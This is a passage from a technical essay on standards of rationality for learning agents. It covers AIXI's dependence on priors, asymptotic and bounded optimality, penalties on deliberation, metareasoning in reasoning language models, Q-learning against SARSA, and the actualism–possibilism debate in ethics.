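Experience does not correct the error, because the two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations while the agent follows π, so their relative weights never change. An agent whose task is to predict bits could keep following a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half right. AIXI learns the true value of its own policy, but not what would have happened had it acted differently. The result extends to any Bayesian agent whose prior we may choose freely over a sufficiently general set of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*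 (2025) still lists it as a reason why AIXI may fail to become optimal.

Leike and Hutter also show that some notions of optimality rule out very little. Every policy, not just AIXI, is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever a rival policy first acts differently, some computable environment gives the original policy a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the rival 0. The Legg-Hutter score does rank policies, but the ranking depends on the choice of machine. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like.

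Bayes-optimality alone does not ensure good behaviour. The dogmatic agent reasons correctly from absurd beliefs, and a defender of the Bayesian standard can rightly say that the fault lies with whoever chose those beliefs. But there is no agreed way to identify sensible priors. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried and failed to find a natural universal machine. They also note that requiring a machine to be simple relative to some reference machine leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

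Even a reasonable-looking prior can keep an agent from learning. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six states. The agent starts at one end, where the reward is 0. The four states in between have a reward of −1, and the far end has a reward of either 1 or −1. Suppose the agent considers these two rewards equally likely and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the far end has a reward of 1, walking there and staying is worth about 3.1. But given the agent's beliefs, the trip is worth about −1.5, even if it can turn back after finding a reward of −1, so it stays where it is. Staying reveals nothing about the far end, so the agent never has a reason to leave.

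### Becoming optimal in the end

One response is to require the agent to learn. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a set of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between the best available value and the policy's own value shrinks to zero over time. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero.

This standard excludes many agents. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails even the weak version for the set of all computable environments, and the agent on the line fails it whenever the far end has a reward of 1. Optimistic agents do better. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers a finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment with the highest achievable return, follows the best policy for it, and discards it if an observation contradicts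 it. Since the set is finite, contradictions must eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives the return predicted by its chosen environment. This is at least as high as the best return in the true environment, because the true environment was always among the candidates.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound how long this can take. With ten environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the best available on at most 414 steps. The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments. This is a serious weakness, because 20 unknown yes-or-no features make more than a million environments. If the agent can rule out values of single features instead of whole environments, the bound grows only with the number of features.

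Other agents have guarantees that rely on random choices. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's value converges in mean to the optimal value for any countable set of environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study AIQI, an agent that predicts its own returns and takes a random action with a fixed small probability. They prove that, for any chosen margin, suitable settings ensure that AIQI's value eventually stays within that margin of the optimum. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own returns, which is a strong condition because those returns depend on the agent's predictions.

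Asymptotic optimality conflicts with the strict axioms. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve the strong guarantee even to within a quarter of the maximum value. The random actions that the axioms rule out can thus help an agent achieve a guarantee that AIXI lacks. The axioms require each action to be the best choice given the agent's beliefs, while asymptotic optimality requires eventual success even in environments the agent considers unlikely, and doesn't limit how much reward the agent may lose before then.

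Another response is to restrict the environments or the prior. Leike and Hutter note that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time passes. For more general environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI becomes optimal if its prior gives some weight to the true environment and, from some point on, its estimate of the best achievable value is never below the true value. In the line example, adding a third possible environment to the prior, with a very large reward at the far end, would make the agent optimistic enough to go there and check. But a designer who doesn't know the true environment can't easily check that a prior is optimistic enough.

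### Irreversible mistakes

Guarantees about the long run mean little if the agent can ruin its prospects early. In Hutter's standard example, one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum reward forever, but nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good outcome.

Asymptotic optimality can require an agent to risk permanent ruin, because it compares the agent only with the best policy still available. An agent that destroys itself is optimal from then on, since no policy could do any better. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 at every step, which is worth 60 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It can also pull a lever once, after which it will permanently receive either 1 or 0 at every step. If the two outcomes are equally likely, pulling the lever has an expected value of 50, so a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't pull it. An asymptotically optimal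 agent has to pull it eventually, because if the lever is good, never pulling it leaves the agent 40 short of the optimum forever. If the lever is bad, the agent loses 60 once but still counts as optimal afterwards.

The same problem arises beyond this example. Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp to be weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what a good optimality criterion would be. The regret bound for Thompson sampling avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

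Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first pessimistically rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment it considers possible, then choose optimistically among the rest. Such an agent would never pull the lever, even if it were 99% sure that the lever was good. In Hutter's example, it would rule out both actions and then have to reconsider them.

A Bayes-optimal agent would pull the lever if it thought the chance of a good outcome was above 60%. This rule is more sensible than always or never pulling it, but it relies entirely on the agent's estimate of that chance. If the agent is wrong about the unknown arm, it finds out after one pull and loses at most 0.6, but if it is wrong about the lever, it finds out only when it is too late. A bad prior therefore does the most damage when experience can't correct it.

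## Judging an agent by what it can compute

Sensible beliefs are of little use to an agent that can't work out what follows from them. Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility requires people to act on every logical consequence of what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts Savage's own example of the problem, in which someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

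There are two main ways to allow for an agent's limited computation. One is to ask which program does best among those the agent's machine can run. The other is to let the agent deliberate as much as it likes, but subtract a penalty for deliberation from its reward.

### Three standards that designers can't use

Russell and Subramanian want to define rationality as a desirable property that real systems can have, so that designers can aim for it. Tournament chess shows that perfect rationality is not such a property. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move given enough time, but it would lose on the clock long before it made its first move. A perfectly rational player would always choose the best move within the time limit, which no program can do.

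The exhaustive chess program is still calculatively rational, because it would eventually find the right move, even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian report that researchers typically built such programs and then tried to speed them up. They suspect that these programs are a poor starting point.

Under metalevel rationality, an agent chooses the best combination of computations and action for each decision, and the computations must select the action. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality in 1971. A metalevel rational chess program with a time limit for each move would examine exactly the positions that lead to the best move it can find in time. But deciding which positions to examine also takes computation, and this problem is often harder than choosing the move. Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, is still useful in practice.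 For example, chess programs use simple rules to decide when to stop looking ahead, though these rules are not guaranteed to be optimal.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Pedro Ortega and four co-authors show why metareasoning can't serve as the definition. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π and C(π) the utility lost by evaluating it. An agent that reasons about this loss maximises U(π) − C(π). If we call this difference U′(π), the agent is again looking for the policy with the highest utility, now measured by U′. Evaluating U′ loses utility too, so the agent needs a further level of reasoning, and so on without end, which is close to the paradox Savage feared.

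### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating programs from the outside. Let M be a machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and V(l,M,E) the expected utility of running program l on M, averaged over the environments E that the designer expects. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*,M,E) = max V(l,M,E), over all programs l in L

Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over every possible mapping from observations to actions, including those that no program on M can implement. A program has to produce the right action at the right moment, so computing it eventually isn't enough. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because if the program thinks for too long, the environment changes in the meantime and the utility falls.

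Suppose the chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory. This is 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Relatively few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify it. An Oxford thesis, *Computationally bounded rationality from three perspectives*, points out that optimal solutions can be intractable to implement or to find. Bounded optimality solves only the problem of implementing them, because the best program is sure to run on the machine but may never be found.

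A bounded-optimal agent can make mistakes that another program on the same machine would avoid. Suppose it blunders on move 20 of a timed game because it stopped thinking after two minutes, when a third minute would have revealed the right move. A program that always thinks for three minutes would find that move, but it may lose more games on time than it saves by avoiding blunders. A program with a special rule for this position would also find it, but the rule takes up memory that could hold something more useful. No program avoids every such mistake, even though each one is avoidable. Russell and Subramanian compare this shift from judging actions to judging programs with the shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting, although philosophers made theirs for other reasons.

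### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian find provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of decision procedures, each of which takes a certain time to run and recommends an action. A procedure's quality is the expected reward for acting on its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

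In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be in 10 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second procedure and achieves a quality of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected quality of 0.25, and no sequence of procedures does better. If the deadline happens to come after 9 seconds, the 7-second procedure would have achieved 0.2 more, but the agent's program was still the right one.

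A simulated mail-sorting machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and letters arrive at random intervals. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one 0, and the machine can also reject a letter. A neural network that runs for t seconds is assumed to read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second and 93% for three. The machine's program could use networks from a set of 40, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds.

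Russell and Subramanian compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. Both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. It was also better at handling more variable gaps between letters. The machine runs a short network first so that it has an answer ready if the next letter comes early. As a result, it missorts some letters that a longer network would have read correctly.

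The example shows that bounded optimality can identify a better design, but only for programs that are fixed sequences of ready-made procedures. Russell and Subramanian expect the strict standard to be hard to meet with a wider choice of programs, and they propose a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists do something similar when they compare sorting algorithms by how run time grows with the length of the list, and ignore constant factors. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

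V*(l,kM,n) ≥ V*(l′,M,n) for every program l′

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. The program would do at least as well as any rival if its machine were k times faster.

The looser standard makes it possible to build a program without knowing what kind of deadline it will face. Such a program runs the best one for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example with three procedures, a machine four times faster completes the 7-second procedure after 2.75 seconds. At every moment it has an answer at least as good as the one the best program would have on the original machine. The standard's weakness is that k can be any size. A program that needs a machine a thousand times faster may meet the standard and still perform terribly on the machine it has,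 so the standard is better for choosing between designs than for judging what a particular agent did.

### Agents with limited memory

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) builds such limits into the reinforcement learning problem, which it defines as finding the agent from a given set that performs best in an environment. A bounded agent has a finite number of internal states, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that chooses actions based on the current state. The state includes everything about the agent, even its learning rule and the weights of its neural network. The paper's main question is when such an agent has stopped learning. One answer it gives is when the number of states needed to produce the agent's future behaviour can no longer fall.

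An agent with too few states may be unable to avoid mistakes. Suppose an agent sees nothing, has two buttons and earns 1 whenever it presses a different button from the one before. With two states, it can remember its last press and earn 1 every time. With one state, the best it can do is choose at random, which earns ½ on average. Half of its presses then repeat the last one, and each of these has a loss of 1 by the true Q*. Limiting the set of agents may also rule out splicing, which is following one permitted agent up to some history and another from there on.

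Memory limits can also change what is rational in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium for players without limits is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists for players with finitely many states, provided that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

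How well an agent uses its memory depends on how it divides up the world. Abel (2019), in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, argues that a rational agent with limited resources must form good concepts, and that a concept is good when it leads to better decisions with the same resources. For example, an agent with little memory might have to plan a route to work through a busy city. Planning every small motor movement would soon fill its memory with possible futures, but it can find a good route if it thinks in larger units such as buildings and doors. Good concepts are simple enough to make planning easy but detailed enough to tell good plans from bad ones. Abel describes this as only an initial theory, but it suggests another source of excusable error, since a concept that usually serves the agent well will sometimes hide a detail that matters.

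### Charging for deliberation

Under Simon's satisficing rule, the agent deliberates until it finds an option that reaches a preset aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian consider this useful for describing how people and organisations decide, but say that it did not become a general account of how they should decide. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* turns a version of satisficing into an optimisation problem by penalising deliberation.

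The agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives the probability of each action if it does not deliberate. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P. To price the change, the paper treats deliberation as a search in which the agent draws options at random until one falls in a target set. If the probability of hitting the target is p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. The paper assumes that the cost f(p) depends continuously on p alone, that smaller targets cost more, and that narrowing the search in two stages costs the same as doing it all at once:

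f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

The only functions that satisfy these conditions have the form

f(p) = −(1/α) log p

The positive number α, called the inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate between information and utility. When α is high, little utility is deducted for deliberation. Ortega and Braun (2011) had already derived a unique conversion law of this kind from axioms in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*.

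Applying this cost to the change from Q to P gives the quantity that the agent should maximise, called the free energy:

F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero if P equals Q and grows as P departs from it. To find the best P, we set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero, with a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

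U(x) − (1/α)[log(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for P(x) gives

P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of Q(x) e^(αU(x)) over all actions. Since F is concave, this is the maximum. If the default gives every action the same probability, Q cancels out and what remains is the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(αU(x)).

Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, the default gives them equal probability, and α is 2. The agent should take the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. The next table compares this with not deliberating and with always taking the better action.

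| Probability of the better action | Expected utility | Cost of deliberation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Becoming certain of the better action would add 0.12 to the expected utility but 0.18 to the cost (0.19 if calculated from the table's rounded figures). With α = 5, the agent takes the better action 99% of the time, and with α = 0.1 only 52%. As α grows without limit, the cost of deliberation falls to zero and the agent becomes perfectly rational. As α approaches 0, the cost becomes prohibitive and the agent follows its default. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) reaches the same two limits by placing a hard cap on how much information the agent can process.

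An agent can produce these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability e^(α(U−U*)), where U is the action's utility and U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. This is satisficing with some randomness in what counts as good enough. In the example, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 13.5% of the time. Out of 100 draws, it accepts the better action about 50 times and the worse one about 7 times, so the better action again makes up 88% of its choices.

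The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* reports a simulation of such a search among a million policies. The number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, while each increase in effort raised utility by less than the one before.

The paper also has an answer to the regress. Its agent tries to maximise U alone, but it runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee and has to act on the best policy it has found so far. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately weighed utility against the resources used in thinking. The agent never evaluates that trade-off, so it needs no further level of reasoning. But the trade-off is then only the observer's description of the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't help the agent decide when to stop thinking.

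### Two verdicts on one action

Suppose that the agent with α = 2 takes the worse action. The action has a loss of 1 under the true Q*. It can't be a mistake by itself under the free energy standard, because that standard applies only to the action probabilities. Over many trials, the agent would be deliberating too little if it took the worse action 30% of the time, and too much if it never took it, even though every action it took would then be the best available.

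Under bounded optimality, we can't judge an agent's choice of a worse action until we specify its machine. If the machine can store a rule that always picks the better action, and can apply it in time without neglecting anything else, then the agent's program is not the best one. If applying the rule would take time away from a more valuable task, the best program may choose the worse action. Thinking reduces the agent's reward only through its effects on what happens in the world, so the agent has no reason to save effort that it can't use elsewhere.

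The two approaches also measure effort differently. The free energy standard measures how far the agent moves from its default, regardless of how many steps the calculation takes. In Savage's bet, an agent that initially considers all ten digits equally likely incurs a penalty of (1/α) log 10 for settling on the right one, whether it is the fifth digit of π or the trillionth. To increase the penalty for the trillionth digit, we would have to lower α for that question. A central assumption of *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* is that α can summarise every limit on deliberation. Bounded optimality handles the bet more naturally, since a program on a given machine either produces the digit in time or doesn't.

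A defender of perfect rationality could reply that neither approach changes which action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, which we use to evaluate a decision, from a prescriptive theory, which recommends what to do. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but we wouldn't use them to improve a child's addition. Similarly, Q* could define the best action while bounded optimality guides what designers build. This division is reasonable, but it leaves open which of the two we should call rational.

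### Costs that depend on distance

The KL divergence does not account for how similar actions are. If an agent is used to contributing 20 tokens to a common fund, a change to 21 seems smaller than a change to 40, but the KL divergence does not reflect this. It also becomes infinite if the agent takes any action that has zero probability under its default.

Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose a measure of processing that does take distance into account. The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where moving probability further takes more effort. If an agent starts out certain to contribute 20, switching to a certain 21 is a distance of 1, and switching to a certain 40 is a distance of 20. Evans and colleagues set a limit on the agent's processing,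 then use a Lagrange multiplier λ to turn that limit into a penalty. The agent's reward at each step is then its utility minus λ times the distance, so existing learning algorithms need little modification.

They examined data from an earlier experiment in which people played a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, players in groups of four received 40 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player therefore maximises their own payoff by contributing nothing. Contributions fell over time, but the great majority of changes from one round to the next were smaller than 5 tokens.

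Evans and colleagues estimated each player's policy from past contributions and compared it with three defaults: an even spread over all contributions, the player's previous policy, and contributing nothing. The KL divergence was generally infinite for the last two. Giving impossible actions a small probability made it finite, but it still grew very rapidly in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance had neither problem with any of the three defaults, so it is more convenient for such data. The comparison did not test whether it predicts what people do, because Evans and colleagues did not train agents using this distance and test them against the players.

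Suppose such an agent looks only one round ahead and its default is its last contribution. Each token it withholds saves it 0.6. If the cost is λ times the distance, the agent drops straight to zero when λ is below 0.6 and never changes when λ is above 0.6. If the cost is λ times the square of the distance, which Evans and colleagues also allow, and λ is 0.1, it reduces its contribution by 3 tokens a round. This resembles the small steps in the data, so a cost of change can explain why people move slowly. It can't explain why the players raised their contributions about as readily as they lowered them, because raising a contribution moves away from the choice that pays best, and this agent would never do that.

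### How long a language model should reason

Metareasoning has become a practical problem for language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because each extra step takes time and computing power. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) cut such reasoning short at various lengths and found that accuracy rose from a low level as the reasoning became longer, then levelled off after a critical point. *Think or Not?* (2025) found diminishing returns from longer reasoning across several models and benchmarks, and in some cases lower accuracy.

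Models also distribute their effort badly between questions. Models told to answer without explicit reasoning sometimes reason anyway, and *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that they do this too little on hard questions and needlessly on easy ones. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) also concludes that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions.

Rationing computation can increase the number of questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model has four units of computation for two questions. On the easy one, it has a 95% chance of answering correctly after one unit and 96% after two. On the hard one, it has a 20% chance after one unit, 40% after two and 60% after three. An even split gives 1.36 correct answers on average, while one unit for the easy question and three for the hard one gives 1.55. The better allocation makes the model slightly more likely to get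 the easy question wrong. If it does, someone who saw only that answer could fairly say that one more unit might have prevented the error.

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes excessive reasoning as a failure of metareasoning. More computation is worthwhile only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it uses, and the paper proposes a separate controller that keeps reassessing whether it does as the reasoning proceeds. *Think or Not?* uses a simpler rule that stops the model once its confidence in an answer passes an adjustable threshold. In tests with five models on six benchmarks, the rule improved both accuracy and efficiency. It is close to Simon's aspiration level and has the same weakness. On a question the model can't solve, its confidence may never reach the threshold, so it would keep reasoning even though more reasoning won't help.

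Whether such control is worthwhile depends on how much computation it uses itself. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) keeps this amount low by training only the choice of whether to begin a long chain of reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) instead uses an agent that reasons explicitly about how to allocate its computation. On four benchmarks with three leading models, this agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The paper adds that as runs grow longer, deciding what work to do "becomes work in its own right".

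The regress is therefore real, but in practice an agent can stop after one level if that level increases reward by more than its computation reduces it. We can check this by comparing whole programs given the same amount of computation, as Russell and Subramanian recommend. *When to Continue Thinking* reports a method that makes existing models' reasoning considerably shorter without reducing performance. If using computation lowers reward at all, the unmodified models were not the best programs for their hardware.

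### Whether every behaviour is optimal under some limit

Both approaches face the objection that they can make any behaviour count as rational. For any agent, however foolish, we can imagine a machine that runs only that agent's program, which is then bounded-optimal because the machine can run no other. Costs can be chosen just as freely, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* acknowledges that for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy optimises.

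The careless agent's behaviour is optimal under different combinations of default and α. At B, care yields 10 and carelessness 0, and the agent is careful 30% of the time. This is optimal if its default is to be careful 30% of the time and α is 0, or if its default is to be careful 10% of the time and α is about 0.135. The utilities are uncertain too, because for a given default the choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by the utilities. An agent with α = 2 and utilities of 1 and 0 chooses exactly like one with α = 1 and utilities of 2 and 0. This makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

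The natural reply is that we must fix the limits independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. An agent can then fail to meet the standards. If we know that the default at B is even, no positive α makes it optimal to be careful only 30% of the time, because an agent following the softmax rule would take the better action more than half the time. We can also estimate α in one task and use it to predict choices in another. An agent that takes the better action 88% of the time when the utilities are 1 and 0 should do so 98% of the time when they are 2 and 0. If it still does so only 88% of the time, we could fit the new choices by halving α, but we would explain nothing by adjusting α whenever a prediction fails.

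The default can also have an independent basis. In *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, Grau-Moya (2015) notes that an agent facing several environments has an optimal default, and derives a rule the agent can use to learn it from samples. We could then compare the agent's actual default with the optimal one, although the result would depend on which environments we included.

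For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian specified the networks, their run times and the pattern of arrivals before they looked for the best program, and most possible programs failed the test. *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) explains human thought as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and claims that this can reconcile the mind's impressive abilities with its apparent irrationality. Such an explanation is convincing only if there is evidence for the limits apart from the errors they are supposed to explain, and that evidence is harder to get for people than for the mail sorter. *Human bounds* (2010) doubts that there are norms for responding well to an individual's limitations, and suggests thinking instead about desirable situations that limited agents can hope to reach. We could then say that it would be better for the agent to be careful at B without accusing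 it of breaking a rule.

For a trained neural network, it also isn't obvious what counts as the machine and what counts as the program. If the machine is only the hardware, almost any trained network is probably far from the best program. If the machine also includes the network's architecture, the possible programs are all the weights the network could have had. If it includes the trained weights too, only one program is possible, so whatever the network does is optimal.

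Whether to count carelessness at B as a fault or a limit depends on what we can change. Someone deciding how to train the network should treat its weights as changeable, and can therefore criticise the carelessness as a fault. Someone who has to use the finished network can't change the weights, so they should treat the carelessness as a limit, like the processor's speed, and take it into account at A, where going on is worth 3 and stopping is worth 5.

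## Judging an action by the agent's own later behaviour

One standard takes the agent's later behaviour as given, like the speed of its processor. An action is then rational if no other action in that state has a higher Qπ, where π is the policy the agent actually follows. Qπ excludes the benefits of care that the agent won't take, so an agent that is careful at B only 30% of the time should stop at A.

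### Walking along a cliff

Two of the best-known learning algorithms differ in exactly this respect. Both keep a table of estimated values Q(s,a), and after each step they move the estimate for the latest action a little way towards a target. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the target is

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, uses

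r + γ Q(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, so it estimates Q* whatever the agent is doing in the meantime, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA estimates Qπ, with the agent's own mistakes included.

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares the two in a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1. Stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both agents are epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so one step in ten is random.

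Q-learning finds the shortest path, which takes 13 steps and runs along the edge. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps if the agent uses the top row. While exploration continues, SARSA earns more reward per episode, because the Q-learning agent sometimes falls. A random step goes in each of the four directions equally often, so the chance of stepping off is 2.5% at each square on the edge and about 22% over ten squares. Falls reduce the reward by more than 20 on average, while the detour reduces it by 4.

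Each of the two extra steps away from the edge has a loss of 2 under Q*, while walking along the edge has none. Under Qπ, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time is right to stay away from the edge. The two measures disagree only while the agent explores. Sutton and Barto note that both methods would reach the optimal policy if ε gradually fell to zero.

The random steps fail the test by Qπ, since stepping off a cliff is never the best action. SARSA plans around them, as if a wind sometimes blew the agent sideways. This makes sense if someone else has fixed ε. If the agent could turn off its own exploration before reaching the edge, the detour would waste four steps.

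### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have debated the same question since the 1970s, as reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). In the standard case, from Holly Smith, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

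Actualists hold that Procrastinate should decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualism corresponds to judging by Qπ and possibilism to judging by Q*. The actualist needs to know what Procrastinate would do in a situation that may never arise. A reinforcement learning agent's policy provides this information, because it specifies how the agent would act in every state.

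The main objection to possibilism is that obeying it can bring about the worst outcome. In a version with higher stakes, the student will commit suicide without a job offer, and possibilism still obliges Procrastinate to agree, even though she won't write the comments. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write them. A friend who knows her habits should tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this, but in their view the friend is giving false advice for a good reason. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told.

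A case closer to reward maximisation involves only the agent's own interests. Smith, who is afraid of flying, would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket she would not board. Christopher Woodard finds it hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitions about such cases are at least mixed, and the cases are connected to the question of whether a rational agent should stick to a plan it will later want to abandon.

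Actualism has its own awkward results. Procrastinate escapes an obligation merely because she is disposed to behave badly. Worse, suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill that one person today. An actualist can add that killing ten people tomorrow would be wrong, just as carelessness at B fails the test by Qπ, but this doesn't change the verdict on today's killing.

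Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept both verdicts on Procrastinate. She ought to agree and write the comments when the options are plans she could carry out over the whole period, but she ought to decline when the options are things she could do right now. The drawback of their view is that they have to deny that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

Others take a middle position based on what the agent can control at the time. Smith proposed in 1978 that a person is able to do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Procrastinate should agree if a firm decision today would get the comments written, and decline if no decision today would. In a trained network with fixed weights, nothing the network does at A changes how it will behave at B, so this compromise gives the same answer as Qπ. The answers can differ for a system that can revise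 its own policy on the way to B.

### Where the two standards agree

In an ordinary MDP with a discount factor below 1, the two standards approve of the same complete policies. An optimal policy passes the test by Qπ, because its Qπ is Q*. The converse takes a short proof. Suppose that π takes only actions with the highest Qπ in every state, so that

Vπ(s) = maxₐ Qπ(s,a)

Let D be the largest amount by which V* exceeds Vπ in any state. In a given state, the excess is at most the largest difference between Q*(s,a) and Qπ(s,a) for any action. Those two values contain the same immediate reward and differ only in the discounted value of the next state, so the difference is at most γD. Therefore

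D ≤ γD

Since γ is below 1 and D can't be negative, D must be 0, and π is optimal.

The policy has to pass in every state, including those it never reaches. Consider an agent that stops at A but would usually be careless at B. It passes at A and earns 5 instead of 10. It fails only at B, which it never visits, so checking only the states it visits would miss the mistake.

A trainer can also safely use Qπ to correct an agent. Changing a policy in one state to an action with a higher Qπ does not lower the policy's value in any state, which textbooks call policy improvement. With finitely many states and actions, repeating this until no such change remains yields an optimal policy. For the agent that stops at A, the first such change is at B, so a trainer who follows Qπ corrects the two decisions in the right order, B and then A. The trainer could not learn this order from the losses under Q*.

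### When the environment responds to the policy

The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent follows. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens without this assumption. One of its examples is a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving will presumably earn more reward. But if the car always drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut in front of it more often. Comparing the two kinds of day doesn't reveal this effect, because the car follows the same random policy on both.

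Bell and colleagues model such situations as Newcomblike decision processes, which are MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities depend directly on the agent's policy, as well as on the state and the action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In this problem, there is a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and an agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

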